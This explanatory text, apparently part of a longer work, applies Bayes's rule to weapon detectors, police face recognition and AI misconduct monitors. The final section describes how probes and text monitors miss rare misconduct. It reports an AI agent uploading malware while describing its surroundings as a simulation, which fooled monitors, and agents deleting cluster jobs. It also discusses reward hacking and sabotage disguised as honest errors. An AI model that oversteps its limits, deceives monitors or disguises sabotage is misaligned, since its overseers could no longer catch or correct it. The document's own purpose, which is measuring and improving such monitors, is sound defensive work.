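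A sensitivity measured on clear pictures of guns can overstate the share of guns that the software would detect in a school. Suppose the software recognises 90% of guns that appear clearly on camera, but only 30% of the guns that students bring to school ever do. Its sensitivity for guns at the school is then 27%. Lowering the score threshold would help it detect some of the guns that are visible but blurred, but would also produce more false alerts. The software still could not detect a gun in a backpack.

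In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. It kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and all three are among the most common objects in a school. The developer, CurvePoint, said that Hempfield was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results.

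The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent said the system came nowhere near that. Even 95% might not have been enough. If it meant wrongly flagging 5% of unarmed students, a school with 1,500 students would have about 75 false alarms every morning. Hempfield is keeping its walk-through weapons detector.

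## Police face recognition

Fewer than 1% of the gun alerts that reached the Baltimore County school district required the police. In London, nearly all alerts from police face recognition cameras are for the right person, although very few passers-by are wanted.

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, sets up face recognition cameras in busy streets to look for people on a watch list, a set of photographs of people it wants to find. Software turns each passing face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the template of every photograph on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software sends an alert if a score passes the threshold. An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

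### Why the alerts are credible

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026. It gives no totals, so the totals below are sums of its rows.

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Faces seen (estimate) | 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,878 |
| Confirmed as true | 2,801 |
| Recorded as true but unconfirmed | 49 |
| Confirmed as false | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,496 |

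The three kinds of alert add up to 11 fewer than the total because six rows contain inconsistent counts. Seventeen false alerts among 4.65 million faces is a false positive rate of about one in 273,000. With 17 false alerts out of 2,878, the precision is 99.4%, and it would still be 97% if every unconfirmed or unclassified alert were also false.

Bayes's rule shows how an alert about such a rare person can be so reliable. The calculation requires the system's sensitivity, which the log does not contain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that a live system from another supplier recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past. If the Met's system has the same sensitivity, about 3,200 listed people passed its cameras, or one face in 1,450. The likelihood ratio of an alert is then 89% divided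 by the false alert rate of one in 273,000, or about 243,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1,449 by this ratio gives odds of 168 to 1, a probability of 99.4%, as in the log.

A reviewer who doubted these alerts because wanted people are rare would therefore nearly always be wrong. But this is true only because the false positive rate is extremely low. The next table changes only that rate. The crowd and the 2,861 alerts that the Met did not find to be false stay the same.

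| False positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 273,000 (the Met's log) | 17 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 5,700 (the other system, at a threshold some forces have used) | about 815 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the official guideline) | about 4,650 | 38% |

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces in England and Wales to keep false alerts at or below 0.1% of faces scanned in most situations. A force could meet that standard and still have more false alerts than true ones.

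Precision also depends on how many people on the watch list walk past the cameras. The British Transport Police tried live face recognition at busy London railway stations in 2026. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the first 330,000 faces produced one false alert and no correct ones. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives a later total of more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests. This false positive rate is lower than the Met's, but one error is too few to measure it well. At the Met's overall alert rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 alerts. The railway's watch list may have been much shorter, the people on it may seldom have used those stations, or the software may have missed them.

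Live face recognition in Britain has become more precise. According to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but true alerts have outnumbered false ones every year since 2022. A reviewer who rightly learned to distrust the alerts in 2018 would be wrong to distrust them now.

### How the police count a false alert

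The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines an alert as confirmed true or false only if officers stop the person and establish who they are. An operator can also judge an alert false by looking at the two images. The Met's log has a column for unconfirmed false alerts, but it contains only zeros. Whenever officers classified an alert without confirming it, they recorded it as true.

Big Brother Watch objects to this practice. Its observers have seen people trigger alerts without being stopped, and say the police sometimes recorded those alerts as true. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the 2026 figures, because only 49 alerts are in this category.

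The official "false alert rate" can also mislead, because it is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. At Barking on 27 January, one alert in ten was false, and the logged false alert rate was 0.006%. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false.

The log also leaves out missed matches. Nobody knows when a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert, so the College of Policing says a force can measure sensitivity only by adding known people to a test list and sending them past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used recordings of such a test. In 2022, 401 volunteers joined the crowds at five London deployments, with instructions to walk past the cameras ten times each. The 89% is an average over these deployments, with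 results ranging from 84% to 93%. It may overstate sensitivity in real use, because the days were sunny and the volunteers had been told not to look down at their phones, while someone avoiding the police may look down on purpose.

The figures also do not show whether a stop was worthwhile. Nearly all of the alerts were correct, but about half ended without an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned.

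### Searching a database for an unknown suspect

Police also use face recognition after a crime, when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. Software compares the picture with a database, such as photographs of people the police have arrested, and returns the most similar faces as candidates. The watch lists in London hold about 18,000 photographs, but these databases can hold millions. Every extra photograph is another chance of a false match.

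Suppose a database holds 10 million people and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. A search will return about ten false matches on average, even if the suspect is not in the database. Over many searches, the share of candidates who are the right person is

share correct = (q × s) / (q × s + N × f)

Here q is the chance that the suspect is in the database, s is the sensitivity, N is the number of people in the database and f is the false match rate per comparison. The top of the fraction is the average number of correct candidates per search, and N × f is the average number of false ones.

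With a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives these results.

| People in the database | Average false matches | Suspect 90% likely to be in it | 50% likely | 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 89% | 82% | 47% |
| 1 million | 1 | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| 10 million | 10 | 7% | 4% | 0.9% |

The odds form of Bayes's rule gives the same answers. If the suspect is 50% likely to be among 10 million people, the chance that a particular one of them is the suspect is one in 20 million. A match has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by one in a million, or 900,000. That is nearly four times the ratio of a London alert, but a match raises the chance to only about 4%.

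A larger database is also more likely to include the suspect. Suppose a police force expands its database from 1 million people to 10 million, raising the chance that it includes the suspect from 50% to 90%. The search now finds the suspect 81% of the time instead of 45%, but the share of candidates who are correct falls from 31% to 7%. The expansion helps if detectives check the candidates as leads, but does harm if they treat them as identifications.

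A stricter threshold reduces false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches the UK's Police National Database, using about 180,000 photographs. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. This 99.9% success rate does not measure how the software performs when the person is absent. Without a threshold, every search for an absent person returns candidates, all of them wrong.

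| Threshold | Misses in 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong results in 1,000 searches for absent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

These rates also depend on the size of the database. If each extra batch of 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk of a false match, a search of 10 million at a threshold of 0.80 would return a wrong person about 78% of the time when the suspect was not in the database. The test pictures were clear, with the faces close to the camera. With blurred security footage, the right person may score no higher than a stranger, so a high threshold would miss many suspects and a low one would return many innocent people.

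### Wrongful arrests

In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the police had run grainy surveillance photographs through a face recognition system, which matched them to him. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up. A search of licence plate records found no sign of his car near the scene. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, alleges in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that the police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. The group counts him among 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match.

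Others spent much longer in jail. Tech Newsday's *Woman jailed after facial recognition links her to crimes she didn't commit* (2026) describes Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked to bank fraud. She spent nearly six months in jail before records proved she had been far away at the time. A North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

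These cases do not show how often database searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody has counted the searches and some people may never learn that software led the police to them. Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* cites a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests. In every case, the police skipped basic steps that would have cleared the suspect, such as checking an alibi or comparing physical descriptions.

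Police forces often point out that a person reviews every match. This reviewer compares the same two faces as the software, and usually knows that the software rated them as similar. The radiologists described earlier moved their estimates towards an AI's prediction even when that made the estimates less accurate. If officers do the same, their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion would be.

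### Why a line-up adds little

Dillon's arrest followed a common pattern. The ACLU of Minnesota reports that Detroit police obtained warrants for Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams based only on a false match and a line-up. In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people the police know to be innocent. The software flagged the suspect for resembling the person in the footage, so even an innocent suspect will probably look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

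An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a search of 10 million people produces a candidate with a 4% chance of being the culprit. A witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 80% of the time and an innocent look-alike 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, so being picked raises the candidate's chance of being the culprit from 4% to about 5%.

Suppose the police had instead found an equally likely suspect through phone records. If innocent, this suspect would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness might pick them only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 8, and the chance that the suspect is the culprit would rise to about 26%. An investigator who gives the first line-up as much weight as the second counts the resemblance twice. This is the correlation neglect described in the section on medical images.

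Choosing fillers who look just as much like the culprit would make the line-up fairer but not solve the problem. With six very similar faces, the witness would pick an innocent candidate about 17% of the time, but also struggle to recognise the real culprit. If the witness picked the culprit 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio would still be only 1.8.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a person's face is much more useful. Bank records, phone locations and work schedules can show where a candidate was, and fingerprints can link a person to the scene. Investigators can also reasonably consider how far away a candidate lives. Someone who lives at the other end of Florida is less likely than a local resident to have been in a particular restaurant, so investigators should require stronger evidence before arresting them. As with wildlife photographs, distance should lower the odds without ruling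 anyone out, because people travel.

### The dispute over base rates about people

Few people would object to using distance in this way, but using ethnicity, sex or age is much more controversial, even when the arithmetic is the same.

The argument for using group rates is that ignoring relevant information makes judgements less accurate. Suppose members of one group are twice as likely as other people to be on a watch list. If the software gives two passers-by equally strong matches, the odds of a correct match are twice as high for the one in that group. An officer who treats the two alike will make more mistakes on average.

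The objection to using group rates is that it is unfair to judge people by what others in their group have done. By Bayes's rule, if the police require the same probability before stopping anyone, they need less evidence to stop a member of the group with the higher rate. They will therefore stop innocent members of that group more often than other innocent people. Some laws restrict the use of group rates for this reason, even though doing so reduces accuracy. American courts may not use them to decide guilt, and insurers in the European Union may not use them to set premiums.

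In face recognition, using group rates may improve accuracy too little to matter. Doubling the odds raises the chance that a London alert is right from 99.4% to 99.7%, and an officer would check the person's identity in either case. For a candidate from the 10-million-person database, doubling the odds raises that chance from 4% to 8%, still far too low for an arrest. Group rates would change decisions only in borderline cases, where officers could often look for better evidence instead.

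The base rates may also be wrong. If police stop one group more often, they will arrest more of its members for offences that go unnoticed in other groups. More of the group's photographs then enter the database, which makes its members seem more likely to be offenders. The same kind of feedback loop occurs when a species map is trained on identifications that people made by relying on the map.

### When a group rate is irrelevant

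Sometimes accuracy and fairness both require people to ignore a group rate. Psychologists tested whether people ignore it in experiments with 5,138 participants. In one scenario, a charity invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses, and doctors are likely to be invited. More men than women are doctors, so a man is more likely to be invited if nothing else is known. But a female doctor is as likely to be invited as a male doctor, so sex makes no difference once the person's profession is known.

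In a parallel scenario, a factory keeps intact spoons and usually discards broken ones, and plastic spoons break more often than metal ones. Once someone knows whether a spoon is broken, its material is irrelevant. In the first experiment, 399 participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely each person was to be invited or each spoon to be kept.

| | Average rating | | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
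| Male doctor | 6.18 | Intact metal spoon | 6.52 |
| Female doctor | 4.36 | Intact plastic spoon | 5.10 |
| Male nurse | 3.70 | Broken metal spoon | 4.91 |
| Female nurse | 5.58 | Broken plastic spoon | 3.73 |

The two ratings in each pair should have been equal, but participants used the irrelevant base rate in both scenarios. They rated plastic spoons lower whether or not the spoons were broken. With people, they favoured whoever fitted the stereotype, rating women higher as nurses and lower as doctors. The researchers call this base rate intrusion, the opposite of the base rate neglect in the taxi problem.

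In a later experiment with 411 participants, the researchers removed the statements about how many men and women would be invited, stopped mentioning the base rates, and described each person or spoon as a distinct individual. The gap between male and female nurses shrank from 1.88 points to 0.15, and the gap for doctors shrank from 1.81 to 0.25. The spoon ratings remained biased. Using only one or two of the changes did not remove the bias about people.

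None of these experiments involved faces or police, but the logic applies to an officer who has stopped someone after an alert. If fingerprints show that the person is not the one on the list, their ethnicity and sex give no further information about whether the match was right. The experiments do not settle the harder dispute over what to do when accuracy and fairness conflict, because they were designed to remove that conflict.

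### Error rates that differ between groups

Group information can also protect people when the classifier makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The National Physical Laboratory's database test found large differences between groups at a threshold of 0.80. The last two rows below combine the test's error rates with two invented base rates, and treat each successful search as returning one candidate.

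| Person in the picture | White | Black man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found when in the database | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Someone else returned when absent | 0.04% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| Candidate is right, if half of suspects are in the database | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 91% |
| Candidate is right, if one in ten is | 99.6% | 96% | 53% |

The same result is therefore much weaker evidence for a black woman than for a white person. A reviewer who ignored this difference in order to treat everyone equally would believe too many false matches of black women. The 9.9% figure is uncertain because the test included only 60 black women, but the difference between black women and black men was statistically significant.

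These errors put people whose photographs are in the database at risk, usually those from the same group as the person in the picture. Each group's risk therefore also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, when the test used equal numbers of pictures from each group, black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the pictures to match arrests in England and Wales, black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

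London's live cameras produce so few false alerts that it is harder to tell whether they treat groups differently. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of ten false alerts in one review involved black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would involve black people about one time in 18 if half the passers-by were black, and about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were. The watch list also matters, because a list with many photographs of black people gives black passers-by more faces to be mistaken for.

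Raising the threshold can remove the difference between racial groups in false matches but create a difference in missed matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the database software returned no false matches for any group. It found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people.

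## Monitors that look for rare misconduct by AI models

Companies that monitor their own AI models for misconduct, such as sabotage, deception or unauthorised attacks on computer systems, have few real cases to test their monitors on and do not know how many cases exist. This makes missed cases harder to measure than in face recognition, where police can send volunteers past the cameras and count how many the system misses.

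Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and using websites, so they produce far more material than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence.

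### Two kinds of monitor

An activation probe reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

A text monitor is a language model that reads what another model wrote and did, then judges whether anything is wrong. It can give reasons for a reviewer to check, but it needs much more computation than an activation probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe needs about a millionth as much.

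The researchers compared the two kinds of monitor on "high-stakes" conversations, meaning ones where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Such conversations are not misconduct, but developers use the same methods to look for both. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write the training examples. The probes read activations from one layer of another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

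The test data consisted of about 6,500 items from six other collections, including medical records and requests to chatbots. GPT-4o labelled the items, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes items. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes items and the best text monitor detected 55%.

Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. For example, it gave a high score to a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but a low score when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

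According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), training data for probes is almost always synthetic, and the amount needed depends on what the probe detects. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 barely affected probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies. For probes that checked whether a model followed instructions, the same cut lowered, by up to 21 percentage points, the chance that a positive example scored higher than a negative one. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset large enough for one kind of misconduct is large enough for another.

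### From a balanced test to real traffic

Half the items in McKenzie and colleagues' test were high-stakes, so with a sensitivity of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, nearly all the probe's flags were correct. In the table, those two rates stay the same and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Correct flags per million items | Wrong flags per million items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
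| 1 in 2 (the test) | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 430 | about 10,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 4 | about 10,000 | 0.04% |

High-stakes requests may be common enough for the second row. Serious misconduct is probably closer to the last.

The false positive rate may also be higher in real use, because the test left out the ambiguous items that a monitor is most likely to get wrong. The test, with about 3,200 low-stakes items, was also too small to measure the very low false positive rates needed when misconduct is rare. If a monitor wrongly flags none of n items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,200 items, that is 0.09%, or about 9,000 false flags in 10 million conversations.

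A monitor can have these problems even if it scores well on a single measure of how it ranks items. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, one form of deception by agents. The probe ranked a deceptive case above a harmless one about 98% of the time. But it detected 57% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false flags on 2% of neutral turns (single steps in a transcript), and only 19% when the threshold allowed 1%. At the 2% threshold, a harmless transcript of 20 turns has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged, if one flagged turn is enough to flag the transcript and the errors are independent.

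The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The result therefore shows that the transcripts contained signs of deception, but not that a probe can find deception in the internal state of the model responsible.

Text monitors can also catch nearly all misconduct and still produce mostly false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task, but raised 1.5 false alarms for each real catch. If the odds of reward hacking were 100 times lower, the same auditors would raise 150 false alarms for each real catch.

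### Chains of monitors

Suppose a model has 10 million conversations and misconduct occurs in 100 of them, or one in every 100,000. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 10,000 other conversations. Its likelihood ratio is 800, but only about 0.8% of its roughly 10,080 flags are correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours.

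A developer can instead pass the flags to a second, more expensive monitor. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 72 of the 80 real cases and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so 42% of the remaining 172 flags are correct.

This works only if the two monitors err independently. The second monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations in general, but the only harmless conversations it receives here are those the first monitor wrongly flagged. For example, both might flag a conversation in which a user asks for a thriller about an AI that sabotages a laboratory. The next table shows how the results change with the share of the first monitor's false flags that the second also flags.

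| False flags that the second monitor repeats | False flags left | Real cases left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 72 | 42% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 72 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 72 | 1.4% |

A chain also loses real cases at every stage. In the example, the first monitor misses 20 and the second discards eight more. Again assuming independent errors, reviewers who instead read everything that either monitor flagged would see 98 of the 100 real cases, but also about 110,000 false alarms.

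Probes and text monitors may work well in a chain because they work differently. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining them usually gave better results than using either alone, even when the text monitor was the weaker of the two, and concluded that they make different kinds of errors.

However, their way of combining the monitors suits balanced data. They sent the text monitor the items whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. The median falls where the probe is least certain if half the items are positive. But when only one in 100,000 is positive, the items near the median are ordinary harmless conversations, and most of the real cases are among the highest-scoring items. A developer looking for rare misconduct should send the highest-scoring items to the text monitor instead.

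Two text monitors are more likely to share errors, especially if both read the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic described such a case in September 2026. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was told in a cybersecurity exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it from there. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later ran new text monitors on the transcript, and those that read the reasoning missed the incident because they treated this description as true. Other monitors, built to block dangerous actions as they happen, detected it.

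### What developers' monitors pass on to people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers used in sequence: activation probes, a model that reviews the text, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the cases that remain.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives figures for an earlier chain. In April 2026, the company's main text monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, which would leave 50 of every 100,000 items. Another tool then summarised the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

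To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts of staged misconduct into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the true share of misconduct it would forward could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

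Misconduct can also occur in traffic that no monitor reads. Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of some kinds of agent traffic. A monitor that catches 80% of the misconduct it reads would catch only 0.16% of all the misconduct in that traffic. The monitor is more likely to read some part of a long task. If an agent makes 500 separate calls to the model, there is a 63% chance that the monitor reads at least one of them.

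*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, says that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. It also describes an agent that deleted many cluster jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. Staff learned of the deletions only from the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

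### Estimating how common misconduct is

The worked example assumed a base rate of one in 100,000, but developers do not know the real one. In principle, they can calculate it from the share of conversations that a monitor flags. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones:

share flagged = s × b + f × (1 − b)

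Solving for b gives

b = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the first monitor flagged 0.1008% of conversations. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0008%, and dividing that by 0.799 gives 0.001%, which matches the true rate of one in 100,000. But the estimate depends on knowing the false positive rate almost exactly.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
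|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.11% | below zero |

An error of 0.01 percentage points is ten times a base rate of one in 100,000, so it overwhelms the estimate. To tell that base rate from zero, the developer would need to know the false positive rate to within about eight flags per million conversations. Measuring it that precisely would take about 60 million conversations already known to be harmless.

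Even with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%, chance alone would typically make the number of false flags vary by about 100 from one batch of 10 million conversations to the next. That is more than the 80 real cases the developer is trying to detect.

The formula works well for common behaviour. If 5% of conversations contained a minor fault, the same error of 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate by only about 0.01 points. For rare misconduct, a change in the share flagged may reflect only a change in the monitor. Anthropic's main text monitor flagged 0.3% of internal traffic in an early version, and 1% after the company let it reason before answering. The traffic may also have changed, but these figures don't show that misconduct tripled.

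A better method is to have people review the flags, count the confirmed cases and divide by the monitor's sensitivity. With 80 confirmed cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the estimate is 100 cases. False flags don't distort this estimate if the reviewers recognise them.

The sensitivity is still uncertain because it comes from tests that may not resemble real misconduct. On one set of difficult test transcripts, Anthropic's monitor flagged 87%. This fell to 63% when the company added 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each transcript, and to 32% when it also added 200,000 tokens after each one. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because in practice it runs the monitor many times over a long transcript. Eighty confirmed cases would imply a total of about 92 at a sensitivity of 87%, but 250 at 32%.

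### Reading what the monitors did not flag

Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example, 20 real cases remain among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 500,000. Reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million of these conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Finding nothing still sets an upper limit on what the monitor missed, by the 3/n rule used above for false positives.

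| Unflagged conversations read, none with misconduct | Highest plausible rate | Missed cases that could remain in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 20 |

Anthropic's researchers read 50 transcripts a week in April. At that pace, the first row alone would take more than a year. Another AI model could read the 1.5 million conversations, but with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,500 harmless ones along with perhaps three real cases of misconduct.

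Small random audits are useful for finding large blind spots. Suppose a monitor never recognises a kind of misconduct that occurs in one in 500 conversations. Reading 1,500 random conversations gives a 95% chance of finding an example, which the developer can then use to train the monitor.

Anthropic says its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the AI models that monitored training and scored tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on the models' scores, and found few important misses. If, for example, they read 360 transcripts and chose 120 of them at random, finding no misses in those 120 would rule out only miss rates above about 2.5%. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks.

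Reviewers can make an audit more efficient by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 15 of the 20 missed cases. Reading 20,000 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But some of the sample should still be drawn at random from all unflagged conversations, because a monitor may give its lowest scores to the kinds of misconduct it detects least reliably.

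### "A model would hardly ever do this"

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript may use a plausibility check, reasoning that the model would hardly ever sabotage its work or attack a real company, so the flag is probably false. For flags in general, this prediction is usually right. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and an AI review of those found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

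OpenAI's figures also suggest that serious misconduct is rare. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of agent transcripts over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most about one per 10,000 transcripts, and none at the highest level. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system.

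Both companies' figures depend on what their searches could find. Anthropic's first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would miss sabotage confined to the company's own computers. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it did not include the transcripts of that incident.

The assumption also rests on experience with past models. Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals, heavy use would have produced warning signs, since they were not good enough at hiding them. The absence of such signs suggests that its training methods tend to produce models without harmful goals. But the company gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the gain in ability over the previous model was unusually large. It also acknowledges that a model determined not to get caught could behave well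 for months, leaving the same record as a harmless one.

### When the base rate changes with the model

A reviewer's base rate can go out of date as soon as a new model comes into use, whereas a species usually takes years to spread beyond its old range. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and a better monitor.

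The rate of misconduct can also fall in newer models. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

These rates are far above one in 100,000 because the test recreated a situation that invites misconduct. In real records, the rate also depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts it searched. Its first search covered 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it thought the model might have had internet access. These included six such runs, or one in 23,500.

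Misconduct was much more common in a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access and without normal safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the model took action against real targets. If the monitor from the worked example flagged one of these runs, the odds of misconduct would be 10/112 × 800, a probability of almost 99%. The same flag on an ordinary conversation has a 0.8% chance of being correct. A reviewer should therefore consider what the model could do in that situation and how similar models have behaved there, instead of using one base rate for all traffic.

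One confirmed case should also make the reviewer more willing to believe other flags about the same model. Thousands of copies may be working at once, and whatever led one to misbehave could affect the rest.

A wrong base rate can make a reviewer dismiss a real case, so developers need responses that are worthwhile even when an alert is probably false, just as a gun alert is worth a second look. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

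### Misconduct that looks like an honest mistake

An AI model could try to avoid detection by choosing misconduct that resembles ordinary work, whereas a bird does not choose its song to mislead BirdNET. For example, the model might sabotage a safety test by introducing a small programming error. Honest errors are far more common than sabotage, so a reviewer who sees one such error will reasonably call it a mistake.

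Several errors may be stronger evidence of sabotage than one. Suppose that honest mistakes are equally likely to make a safety method look better or worse than it is, while a saboteur's mistakes always make it look worse. Each mistake that makes the method look worse then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of sabotage. If sabotage has a base rate of one in 100,000, it becomes more likely than not after 17 independent mistakes of this kind in a row.

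However, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's common errors include mistakes that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. If nine in ten honest mistakes have this effect, each such mistake has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and 17 of them raise the odds of sabotage about sixfold, to roughly six in 100,000.

Repeated misconduct would also give a monitor more chances to catch it. Anthropic argues that a model willing to misbehave would probably do so more than once. If it decided independently, with the same probability, at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attempt would be at most about 37%. A monitor with 80% sensitivity would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of three attempts if its misses were independent. But a disguise that worked once could work every time, and the monitor might then miss all three.

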